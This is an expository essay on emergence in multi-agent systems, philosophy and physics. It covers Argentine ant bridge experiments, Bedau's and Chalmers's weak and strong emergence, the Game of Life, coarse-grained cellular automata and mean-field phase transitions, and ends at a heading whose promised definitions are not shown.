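# Emergence in multi-agent systems: its definitions and types, compared with emergence in physics and complexity science

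## What does it mean to call the behaviour of many agents emergent?

Emergence is the appearance of a pattern or behaviour that belongs to a system of many interacting parts as a whole, and not to any one part. The usual examples are ant trails, flocks of birds and traffic jams. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) use all three in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, and observe that most of the literature defines emergence only vaguely, as global behaviour that arises from the interactions of local parts. That definition fits a market, a robot swarm and a pot of boiling water equally well. People who accept it can still disagree about whether emergent behaviour must be unplanned, unexpected or beyond explanation.

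Researchers who work on large language models also use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that small models lack and larger ones show, sometimes appearing abruptly as model size increases. This use of "emergent" is different because it compares single models of different sizes, rather than a group with its members.

### Agents and levels of description

An agent is a unit that senses some of its surroundings and chooses its own actions, whether by a fixed rule, a plan or a learned policy (a mapping from what it senses to what it does, acquired through training). Ants, warehouse robots and programs that use a language model to pick their next step are all agents in this sense. A gas molecule is not an agent, because it only moves as forces push it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and affect one another, either directly, as when one ant touches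 another, or through marks they leave in the environment. Biologists call coordination through such marks stigmergy.

To call a behaviour emergent, we need at least two descriptions of the same system. The micro level describes the individual agents or particles, and the macro level describes the whole. De Wolf and Holvoet treat the levels as points of view, which is the safest reading because nothing is micro or macro in itself. An ant, for example, is part of a colony and also a whole made of cells. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, point out that a gas can likewise be described thermodynamically or, one level down, statistically, and that the choice may depend on the purpose.

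A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from the detailed states of the lower description to the fewer, summary states of the higher one. Suppose ten ants cross a river one after another, each using either bridge A or bridge B. There are 1,024 possible sequences of choices. If an observer records only the number of crossings on A, eleven summary states remain, and 252 different sequences all count as "five on each". If the observer records only whether A, B or neither has more than 80% of the traffic, three states remain. Whether the lost detail matters depends on the question being asked.

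### Ants on two equal bridges

Workers of the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, lay a chemical called pheromone as they walk, and other workers tend to follow its smell. In 1990 a Belgian group under Jean-Louis Deneubourg gave a colony a bridge that split into two equal branches. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) recount in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* that the ants at first used both branches in similar numbers and eventually selected one.

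Goss and colleagues published an earlier series of experiments from the same group in 1989. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) reports that in 23 of 26 runs with equal branches, more than 80% of the ants took the same branch. They preferred one branch in 10 of those runs and the other in 13, so a hidden advantage of one side is an unlikely explanation. *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (Manoj and Ganga Prasath, 2026) notes that the preference became visible four to eight minutes after the experimenters put the bridge in place, and that between 317 and 1,043 ants crossed in ten minutes.

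Deneubourg's group explained the outcome with a rule for a single ant at the fork. The probability that it takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

Here A and B are the numbers of ants that have already crossed each branch, used as a proxy for the pheromone on it. The constant k represents the attraction of an unmarked branch. The larger k is, the more crossings it takes before pheromone has much effect on the ants' choice. The exponent n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. *Parameter estimation of a two-colored urn model class* (Le Goff and Soulier, 2014) gives the 1990 values as n = 2 and k = 20.

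The first ant finds no marks and takes either branch with probability one half. Suppose that, by chance, the first ten ants all take A. The next ant then takes A with probability 30² / (30² + 20²), or 0.69. With an exponent of n = 1, the probability would be only 0.60. A smaller constant k also raises the probability. For another species, *Lasius niger*, *The Trail Less Traveled* gives k = 6 with the same exponent, so the same ten crossings would raise the probability to 0.88.

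| Crossings on A | Crossings on B | A's share so far | Probability that the next ant takes A (k = 20, n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none yet | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.86 |

The two rows with a 60% share show how one bridge takes over. After ten crossings, the next ant takes A with a probability below A's share so far, so traffic tends back towards an even split. After a hundred crossings, the probability is above A's share, so traffic tends away from an even split. For n = 2, the switch comes when A times B passes k², which is 400 here, or about 20 crossings on each branch. From then on, a lead tends to grow because more crossings leave more pheromone, which draws more ants.

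The pheromone on the ground records past choices, but an ant at the fork responds only to the smell just ahead of it on either side. It does not measure or compare the branches or count the traffic, and it has no access to what the colony as a whole has done.

The feedback has to form a closed loop. Manoj and Ganga Prasath built a model in which only ants returning with food mark the branches and only outbound ants follow the marks. In that case, equal branches carry equal traffic, whatever the size of the colony. One branch took over only when ants marked and followed in both directions, as Argentine ants do. At the modellers' settings, outbound ants also had to mark at a rate at least about nine-tenths that of returning ants.

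The experimental result is more secure than the rule. According to Le Goff and Soulier, if the exponent n is above 1, all ants eventually take the same branch. If n is below 1, they eventually split evenly. If n and k are both exactly 1, the share on branch A is equally likely to settle anywhere between none and all. Le Goff and Soulier sent Argentine ants through a fork one at a time, in 50 trials of 100 ants each. The ants seemed to settle on one branch in fewer than ten trials. The maximum-likelihood estimate of n was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.99, which leaves open both convergence on one branch and an even split. Von Thienen adds that Deneubourg's group chose k and n to fit the behaviour of whole colonies. When he used values derived from the ants' measured responses to pheromone, the original model no longer reproduced the group's related experiments with a short and a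 long branch.

Perna and colleagues studied a lower level by tracking single ants in an open arena. The ants turned in proportion to the difference between the pheromone on their left and right, divided by the total. This response is not steep, but a steep curve like Deneubourg's follows from it mathematically if one adds random error to each ant's heading. The choice rule, which serves as the micro level in the bridge model, is therefore already a macro description of an ant's many small turns.

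### Four claims in one word

Most observers would call the lopsided traffic emergent. They could mean any of the following:

- no single ant has the property;
- nobody programmed it;
- it surprises whoever is watching;
- it cannot be derived from the ants and their rule.

One can accept some of these and reject others, and arguments about emergence go wrong when they slide from one to the next.

The English philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in 1875, using chemical compounds as his example. He called an effect a "resultant" if one can trace how each component contributes to it, and an "emergent" if one cannot. An emergent arises from its causes "in a form which does not display the agents in action" (quoted by De Wolf and Holvoet). By "agents" Lewes meant causes at work, not units that sense and choose. His distinction depends on what an observer can trace. In the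 1920s, a loose movement of scientists, philosophers and theologians borrowed the word and used it mainly to argue against reductionism, the view that a system reduces to the sum of its parts. Their claim was much larger and concerned the system itself.

In an ant colony, 80% of the traffic can run over one branch, a property no single ant can have. The colony's total weight also belongs to no single ant, but nobody finds that remarkable. Unlike weight, trail-following does not shrink smoothly with the colony. *How many more is different?* (Calvert, Richa and Randall, 2025) cites experiments in which colonies of 700 or more pharaoh ants foraged along pheromone trails, while colonies of 600 or fewer did not, even though a colony of 600 would have about six-sevenths of the weight of a colony of 700.

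The phrase "nobody programmed it" needs more care. No ant carries an instruction to favour branch A, and no ant directs the rest, but this absence of control belongs to self-organisation, a separate notion. In a simulation, or in a swarm of robots that lay virtual pheromone, somebody does write the rule. A programmer who sets n = 2 because she knows that an exponent above 1 leads one branch to take over has programmed the takeover, though not which branch wins. The traffic would look the same if she had typed the 2 by accident. Whether anyone intended a pattern is therefore a fact about the system's history, which can't be determined by watching the ants or robots.

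How surprising a behaviour is depends on the observer and the observer's methods. Calvert and colleagues work through a second model of ants on two equal paths, one that Föllmer and Kirman proposed and that involves no pheromone. Each ant switches path spontaneously at a rate s. It also meets other ants at a rate r and joins any from the other path. On average, recruitment in the two directions cancels, leaving only the spontaneous switching, which pulls the traffic towards an even split. An analyst who works with averages will therefore expect even traffic in a colony of any size.

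In simulations of the same model with r = 1 and s = 0.02, however, a colony of fewer than about 50 ants concentrates on one path, then switches to the other, and only larger colonies spread over both. Calvert and colleagues derive this threshold, which is roughly r/s + 1, by comparing the rate at which the number of ants on a path rises from x − 1 to x with the rate at which it falls from x back to x − 1. The standard method instead compares the rates of rise and fall when the number is x. This small correction removes the surprise without changing how the model ants behave.

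So a surprising result may still be derivable, as the bridge model shows. Mathematicians have proved that, for any n above 1, the rule leads to one branch getting all the later traffic. The rule does not determine which branch, because it treats A and B alike, but with a record of every ant's choice, the winner can be found by counting. However, a biologist who watched one ant on a clean bridge would see the equivalent of a coin toss and could learn nothing about n. Little can be derived from the parts unless they include how ants respond to one another's marks.

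Anyone who says that a group's behaviour cannot be derived from its parts must specify what the derivation may start from and what methods it may use. Philosophers' two main categories are weak emergence, where the outcome can be derived from the micro-level rules only by simulation, and strong emergence, where no method can derive it from them, even in principle.

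## Can a group's behaviour be derived from its members' rules?

A group's behaviour can often be derived from its members' rules, but only by running the rules and seeing what happens. *Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), bases a definition on this. Bedau began by noting that emergent phenomena seem to depend on underlying processes and yet be somehow autonomous from them. These features seem to conflict, and philosophers have reconciled them in more than one way.

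### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it and its parts cannot. A cup of water can be transparent, for example, but a single water molecule cannot. This condition is very easy to meet. The shape of a circle meets it, because a single point has no shape, yet the shape follows directly from the fact that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre. Bedau calls such a property "resultant", much as Lewes did.

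Weak emergence adds the condition that a macro property can be derived from all the micro facts about a system, but only by simulation. These facts are the system's rules, its starting state, whatever enters or leaves it, and the outcome of every chance event. Bedau uses "simulation" to mean working out the next state of every part from its present surroundings, combining the results, and repeating this for each moment in turn. A property is not weakly emergent if it can be derived by a shortcut, such as a formula that gives the state at noon without working through the morning.

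In Bedau's account, a strongly emergent property cannot change unless something changes at the micro level, but has causal powers that do not come from the combined powers of the parts. He accepts that strong emergence is logically possible, but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no role for it in current science.

David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives "strong" and "weak" different meanings. He calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. His 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*, quoted on the website Closer to Truth, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the lower level. A phenomenon is weakly emergent, for Chalmers, if truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. Weak emergence in his sense therefore depends on the observer's expectations,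 while in Bedau's sense it depends on which derivations exist.

Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes weak from strong emergence by whether each is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. Some agent researchers, such as Jochen Fromm, use "strong" in yet another sense.

### The Game of Life

Both Bedau and Chalmers illustrate weak emergence with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by one local rule. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule has two parts:

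- a living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies;
- a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Nothing is left to chance, so the starting pattern fixes everything that follows. The best-known pattern is the glider, which consists of five living cells:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
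. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the cell at the lower left die because each has only one living neighbour. Two dead cells with three living neighbours come alive, one at the left edge and one below the bottom row. In each later step, two more cells die and two come alive. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell further down and one cell further right. The cells only switch between alive and dead, so only the pattern moves, although nothing in the rule refers to movement.

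The glider's movement is nominally emergent, since a single cell cannot glide, but it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because we can predict it without working through every step. After checking four steps, we know that on an otherwise empty grid the glider will have moved 250,000 cells diagonally after a million steps.

Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, instead grows irregularly, scattering debris and emitting gliders. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, and the stable pattern that remains fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

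| Kind of emergence | Test | The glider's travel | The R pentomino's settling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (Bedau) | The parts cannot have the property | Yes | Yes |
| Weak (Bedau) | Derivable from the micro facts, but only by simulation | No | Yes, unless a shortcut exists |
| Weak (Chalmers) | Unexpected, given the low-level principles | Yes, for most people | Yes, for most people |
| Strong (Bedau) | Has causal powers that do not come from the parts | No | No |
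| Strong (Chalmers) | Not deducible from low-level truths, even in principle | No | No |

Running a pattern does not always show what will eventually happen to it. Patterns called glider guns emit gliders at regular intervals, and others called eaters destroy any glider that hits them. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and suitable clusters of guns and eaters work like the logic gates in a computer. Conway proved that one can arrange such gates into a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any algorithm.

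Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. (If there were such an algorithm, a program could apply the algorithm to itself and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.) Any program can be translated into a Game of Life pattern that settles down if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down would therefore solve the halting problem. Bedau concludes that no such algorithm exists, so whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down is undecidable.

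Undecidability applies to questions about arbitrary patterns over unlimited time. We can always determine whether a given pattern has settled by step 10,000 by running 10,000 steps and checking. If it has not, it may still settle later, and no general method can rule this out.

### Irreducible rules and predictable summaries

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps drastically faster than running them all. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. For contrast, he describes a variant of Life in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square whose side after *t* steps is 2*t* + 1 cells, so anyone can work out the millionth step on paper.

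Wolfram studied even simpler automata, with a single row of black or white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules produce patterns that soon freeze or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random, or structures that move and interact. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules of these more complex types are computationally irreducible. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to model.

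In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied that this pessimism assumes we want to predict every detail, when usually we want a summary. They therefore looked for coarse-grainings of all 256 rules, and reported the work at length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

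Their procedure cuts the row into blocks of N cells and assigns each block a summary state, which several different blocks may share. They then look for a new rule that acts on the summaries alone. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule for one step. (Physicists say that such maps commute.) The attempt fails if two rows with the same summary later have different summaries, because the summary has then lost information needed to predict later summaries.

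Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour summary of blocks of up to four cells. Blocks of four cells alone have 65,534 such summaries, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. They also tried treating two block states as the same, then merging any others needed to make the summary consistent. They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They did not know whether coarse-graining these rules is impossible in principle, but suspected that they had failed only because of limited computing power.

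A summary can predict part of rule 146's behaviour without tracking every cell. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and called a block black only if all three cells were. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a black block stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white block never turns black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a constant rate. A run of 300 black cells loses one cell at each end per step and is gone after 150 steps, whatever the rest of the row does. The summary leaves out the fine texture around the run, which is the part that looks random.

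A summary can be as complex as the original, so finding summaries for 240 rules does not show that all 240 are predictable. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, either. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven undecidable, and the predictable summary they found for it is trivial. The sequence white-black-white-black-white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so a summary that records only whether a block shows this sequence is blank from then on. They found a better case in a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik, which can emulate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik left part of the rule undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their current state in those cases. Grouping the cells in pairs then gave a four-state summary that never changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of lasting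 structure and omits the complicated activity around them.

It can therefore be impossible to predict a system exactly even when predicting some of its macro quantities takes almost no computation. We can't choose these quantities freely, because most summaries fail the consistency test. Rule 184 is a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, in which each car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. If we record only whether each pair of cells holds no car, one car or two, we can predict future records from the current one alone. Except at the edges of jams, the three values correspond to empty road, free-flowing traffic and a jam, so we can forecast the jams without following any particular car.

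In the model of ants on two equal bridges, it is also easy to predict that one branch will take over when the exponent is above 1, but harder to predict which one. The takeover has been proved, so this macro fact is nominally emergent but not weakly emergent. Even with all the random numbers behind the ants' choices, the obvious way to find the winning branch is to go through the ants in order, because each ant's probabilities depend on the choices before it.

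### Is the need for simulation only temporary?

Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, object that the need for simulation seems to be a temporary limit of our knowledge, since a phenomenon that we can now derive only by simulation may later be given a neat proof. A surprising pattern would go from weakly to merely nominally emergent as soon as someone explained it with a formula. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, have a similar worry that "impossible to derive" may only mean that nobody has done it yet.

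Bedau answers that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone later discovers a shortcut, that shows the property was never weakly emergent. He also argues that the speed of calculation doesn't matter. A calculator that could simulate the whole system in what seems to us an instant would still have to go through every step, so its derivation would have the same form as ours.

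This makes the definition objective but hard to apply. To be certain that a property is weakly emergent, we would have to prove that no shortcut exists, and for most systems we have no such proof. In practice, "weakly emergent" usually means that nobody has found a shortcut yet, and one may still be found. In Föllmer and Kirman's model of ant recruitment, for example, a small correction to the standard calculation was enough to derive behaviour that the calculation had missed.

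Bedau allows for degrees of weak emergence. Some properties could in principle be derived without simulation, but the derivation is so long that in practice we must simulate. Others could be derived only by an infinitely long simulation. In the paradigm case, which lies between these, a finite simulation is both necessary and sufficient.

Another problem is that Bedau's definition includes noise. In another variant of Life, in which birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours, almost every starting pattern grows into a spreading, chaotic mass. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict that the mass will spread, but predicting the exact arrangement of its cells still requires simulation. The arrangement therefore counts as weakly emergent, even though it shows no order that anyone would want to explain. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes excluding such cases by also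 requiring macro states to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list can capture them.

### Does the whole act on its parts?

People often say that an emergent pattern acts back on the parts that produce it. A traffic jam slows the cars that make it up, and an ant trail draws in ants. Philosophers call this downward causation, and Jaegwon Kim argued in the 1990s that it faces a dilemma. Suppose a macro property causes a micro event, such as one ant's turn to the left. The event also has micro causes, and if the micro laws are complete, these are already sufficient, so the macro property contributes nothing. If the macro property instead makes the ant do something the micro causes would not have produced, it violates the micro laws. Kim also saw a risk of circularity, because the macro property depends on the conditions it is supposed to change.

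Bedau replies that macro and micro causes compete only if they are separate things. An ocean wave knocks over a sandcastle and dislodges a grain of sand. Because the wave consists of moving water, the wave and the water are not competing causes of the grain's movement. Similarly, a glider gun in the Game of Life that fires every 46 steps causes a certain cell in the gliders' path to be alive for four steps, dead for 42, and then alive again. The gun does this entirely through the ordinary rule for neighbouring cells. The causation is not circular either, because the gun at one moment affects cells at later moments and cannot alter the conditions from which it arose.

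For Bedau, the gun is more than a label for many small causes. He compares it with a disorderly pattern that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, which the histories of the individual cells explain completely. A cell-by-cell description of one gun leaves out the fact that many different arrangements of cells are guns, and that any of them that fired the same kind of glider would have produced the same stream. Bedau considers such regularities objective features of the system, not just a convenience for us.

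His reply succeeds by giving up the claim that Kim attacked, that the whole has causal power beyond that of its parts in combination. Those who want to keep that claim have to reject the completeness of the micro laws. Gillett, in *Strong Emergence as a Defense of Non-Reductive Physicalism*, identifies this completeness as the real obstacle and argues that critics confuse it with physicalism. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in a world where certain high-level configurations have consequences that the ordinary low-level laws do not cover. He knows of no clear example, and thinks the most likely place to find one is measurement in quantum mechanics, on some interpretations. Carroll and Parola point out that if consciousness were strongly emergent in this way, the physics that describes electrons accurately elsewhere would have to give wrong predictions for electrons in a brain.

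The ant bridge does not require so strong a claim. "The trail leads the ants over branch A" is shorthand for ants following the pheromone of earlier ants and adding their own. At each step, either an ant marks the ground or the marked ground affects an ant's choice, and the 80% share of traffic is not an additional cause. The choice rule implies that if an experimenter swapped the surfaces of the two branches after a trail had formed, the next ants would mostly follow the pheromone onto the branch that had previously carried little traffic.

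The statement about the trail is nevertheless true and useful. If we replaced the ants with others that follow the same rule, one branch would still take over, just as any glider gun of the right type would produce the same stream. Christen and Franklin's *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science* similarly concludes that what complexity scientists call emergence is consistent with most forms of reductionism and doesn't involve the kind of downward causation that philosophers dispute.

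In human groups, the behaviour of the whole can affect members more directly. Dessalles and colleagues note that people can perceive social phenomena and change their behaviour accordingly. An investor who sells because a share index has fallen is responding to a macro quantity, which an ant at the fork cannot do. But the index still reaches her as a number on a screen that somebody calculated from individual trades, so the causal chain again runs through particular people and things.

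### Can a computer program show strong emergence?

A program's behaviour cannot be strongly emergent, in Chalmers's sense, relative to the program itself. The code, the inputs and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" choices) determine every step of a run, provided that the hardware works. Anyone who has all three can deduce any macro property of the run by repeating it, however long that takes.

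Chalmers gives an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which an operating system becomes overloaded when about 35 people use it. No programmer set this number, and perhaps nobody expected it, but it follows from the code and what the users do. Chalmers treats neural networks similarly. Their "cognitive" behaviour can be deduced, perhaps with great difficulty, from the simple units that produce it, each of which adds up signals and compares the total with a threshold.

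Messages and sensor readings that a program receives while it runs are part of its input. Someone who has only the code lacks these low-level facts, and may therefore be unable to deduce what a group of such programs will do.

Undecidability does not defeat the argument. No algorithm can determine in advance whether an arbitrary Life pattern will ever settle down, but Chalmers's test allows the deduction to start from all the low-level facts at all times. Whether the pattern settles is easy to deduce from the complete history of every cell.

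Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, and some program had experiences, no one could deduce facts about those experiences from its code either. The program's behaviour could still be derived, because its code, inputs and seed would determine all of it.

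## What do physicists mean by emergence?

Physicists usually call a behaviour emergent if a large collection of simple parts shows it but a handful of them could not, even though the parts obey the same laws in both cases. This use goes back largely to the condensed-matter physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he fully accepted reductionism, the view that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, living or not. But he denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. For example, physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it.

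A delay of 30 years shows that a deduction was hard to find, but it may have existed all along. Anderson's more specific argument concerns symmetry. A system has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints, such as directly and in a mirror. In an ammonia molecule, one nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics favour neither side, and the nitrogen passes through the triangle and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule is as symmetrical as the laws. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts in the same way at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride invert, although in theory it must. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert in practice.

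Some crystals have a positive and a negative end. Such a crystal would have exactly the same energy if its ends were swapped, but no ordinary disturbance would swap them within the age of the universe. The crystal's state therefore lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it. Anderson called this broken symmetry, and in his examples it comes from size alone.

### A magnet in one equation

The simplest model with a broken symmetry describes a magnet. Pierre Curie's measurements in 1895 showed that iron, nickel and magnetite each lose their magnetism at a definite temperature when heated. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) recounts that Pierre Weiss proposed the model in 1907 to explain these measurements.

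The model consists of N spins, tiny magnets that point either up (+1) or down (−1). The magnetisation m is their average, so m = 1 if all point up and m = 0 if half do. Every spin interacts equally with every other, so only the average m affects each spin. Physicists call this a mean-field model. With a coupling strength of 1 and no outside magnetic field, a spin has energy −m when it points up and +m when it points down, so its energy is lower when it agrees with the majority.

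Heat works against agreement. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−energy/T), so

P(up) = e^(m/T) / (e^(m/T) + e^(−m/T))

The average value of the spin is P(up) − P(down), which simplifies to tanh(m/T). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. Since all the spins are alike, this average must equal the m we started with:

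m = tanh(m/T)

We can solve the equation by guessing a value of m, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result.

| Temperature T | Next three values after a guess of 0.1 | Final m | Share of spins pointing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.083, 0.069, 0.058 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.111, 0.122, 0.135 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.197, 0.376, 0.636 | 0.96 | 98% |

For small m, tanh(m/T) is almost exactly m/T, so each repetition shrinks a small imbalance if T is above 1. If T is below 1, each repetition enlarges the imbalance until the curve flattens out. The critical temperature is therefore exactly 1. Below that temperature, m = 0 still solves the equation, but that state is unstable because even the slightest majority grows.

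This example illustrates three terms from physics. The magnetisation m is an order parameter, a macro quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and non-zero in the ordered one. The change at T = 1 is a phase transition. The magnet also shows spontaneous symmetry breaking. Swapping up and down everywhere would leave every energy unchanged, so both m = +0.53 and m = −0.53 solve the equation at T = 0.9, yet the magnet settles into only one of them. The ant bridge has a similar symmetry, since the choice rule treats A and B alike.

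*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of transition, and the magnet has both. If we cool it through T = 1 without a field, m grows continuously from zero. If we hold it at T = 0.5 and change an outside field from slightly down to slightly up, m jumps from −0.96 to +0.96, which physicists call a first-order transition.

In the previous section's terms, the magnetisation of the whole is nominally emergent, because a single spin cannot be 76% up. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because one line of algebra gives its value without a simulation.

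### Why a sharp transition needs infinitely many spins

The equation m = tanh(m/T) is exact only for infinitely many spins. With a finite number, as Kadanoff explains, neither the jump nor the sharp onset at T = 1 can occur. All the macro quantities follow from one sum, the partition function, which adds up e^(−energy/T) over every possible arrangement of the spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and field, and so does any finite sum of such terms. The sum is also positive, so its logarithm is smooth too. The magnetisation comes from the slope of that logarithm, so it can have a jump or a corner only if the sum is infinite. Physicists were still arguing about this in 1937, when Hendrik Kramers, chairing a session in memory of Van der Waals, held a vote on whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition.

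Finite magnets change steeply instead. Suppose we hold the model at T = 0.5 and apply a very weak upward field of 0.001. The long-run average of m then depends on the number of spins:

| Number of spins | Average m in a field of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 |

Reversing the field reverses the sign. Ten thousand spins therefore go from almost all pointing one way to almost all pointing the other within a range of field that hardly affects ten spins. With ordinary instruments, the change would look like a jump. *Theories of Matter* (2010), also by Kadanoff, makes the same point about natural systems, whose transitions look very sharp but are slightly rounded.

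Broken symmetry is also a matter of degree in a finite magnet. Without a field, ten spins at T = 0.5 all point the same way 72% of the time and split five against five only 0.4% of the time. If spins flip one at a time, the magnet must pass through the even split to reverse. With ten spins, this happens occasionally, so the long-run average magnetization is zero. With 100 spins, the even split occurs less than one part in 10^15 of the time, and reversals are so rare that the average over all time does not describe what we would see. The molecules in Anderson's series similarly reverse more slowly as they get larger, though by a quantum process.

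Kadanoff concludes that, strictly speaking, no phase transition ever happens in a real object, and that the concept is a product of the imagination, extrapolated from large bodies. By that standard, water boiling in a kettle does not undergo a phase transition. Paul Mainwood suggested avoiding this problem by saying that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if it is large enough and the infinite version of it has a singularity (a jump, corner or infinite peak). "Large enough" has no precise threshold, but the everyday word "boil" is also vague.

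### Why microscopic details drop out

Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation, m, grows as a power of the distance from that temperature. Physicists call this power a critical exponent. In the mean-field model, m is close to √(3(1 − T)), so the exponent is 1/2, which *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013) also derives. The formula gives 0.17 at T = 0.99 and 0.017 at T = 0.9999, which is a hundred times closer to the critical temperature.

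Very different materials can have the same critical exponents. According to Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, magnets share theirs with fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, although a fluid contains nothing like a spin. Physicists call this universality. They explain it with the renormalisation group, a procedure that repeatedly blurs the description of a system. For spins on a square grid, where only neighbours interact, it could go as follows:

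1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three spins, and replace each block by a single spin that points the way most of its members do.
2. Shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
3. Work out which interactions between the new spins would give the same large-scale behaviour. They may differ from the old ones in strength and in kind.
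4. Repeat.

How many times we can usefully repeat this depends on the correlation length, roughly the distance over which the fluctuations of one spin are related to those of another. Each round divides the correlation length by three. At the critical point it is infinite, so it remains infinite after every round. The system looks similar at every scale, and the interactions approach a fixed point, a set of values that another round leaves unchanged.

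Near the fixed point, each round multiplies any small departure by a constant factor. If the factor is above 1, the departure grows, and physicists call it relevant. An outside field and the distance from the critical temperature are both relevant. If the factor is below 1, the departure fades and is called irrelevant. Suppose some detail of the forces between atoms shrinks to a third of its strength in each round. In a magnet with a correlation length of 10 spacings, two rounds reduce that length to about one spacing, and the detail still has a ninth of its strength. If the magnet is closer to its critical point and the correlation length is 1,000 spacings, the same reduction takes six rounds, which leaves the detail with 1/729 of its strength. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same fixed point, which determines their exponents.

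Some features of a system, such as its number of dimensions, still matter near the critical temperature. Ernst Ising found that the model now named after him, in which neighbouring spins interact, has no phase transition when the spins form a single line. On a two-dimensional grid it does have one, but the magnetisation has an exponent of 1/8, so coming a hundred times closer to the critical temperature reduces m by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 10 in the mean-field model. Butterfield and Bouatta describe thin films that behave like three-dimensional matter until the correlation length reaches the thickness of the film, and like two-dimensional matter from then on. The critical temperature also differs from material to material.

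For Kadanoff, crude models are worth studying because of universality, which allows a model to describe a phase transition correctly even if it misrepresents the atoms. This holds only near a critical point, and only for quantities that the fixed point controls.

### Two formal definitions

Broken symmetry and universality are examples of emergence, and physicists have often left it at examples. Two recent papers offer definitions.

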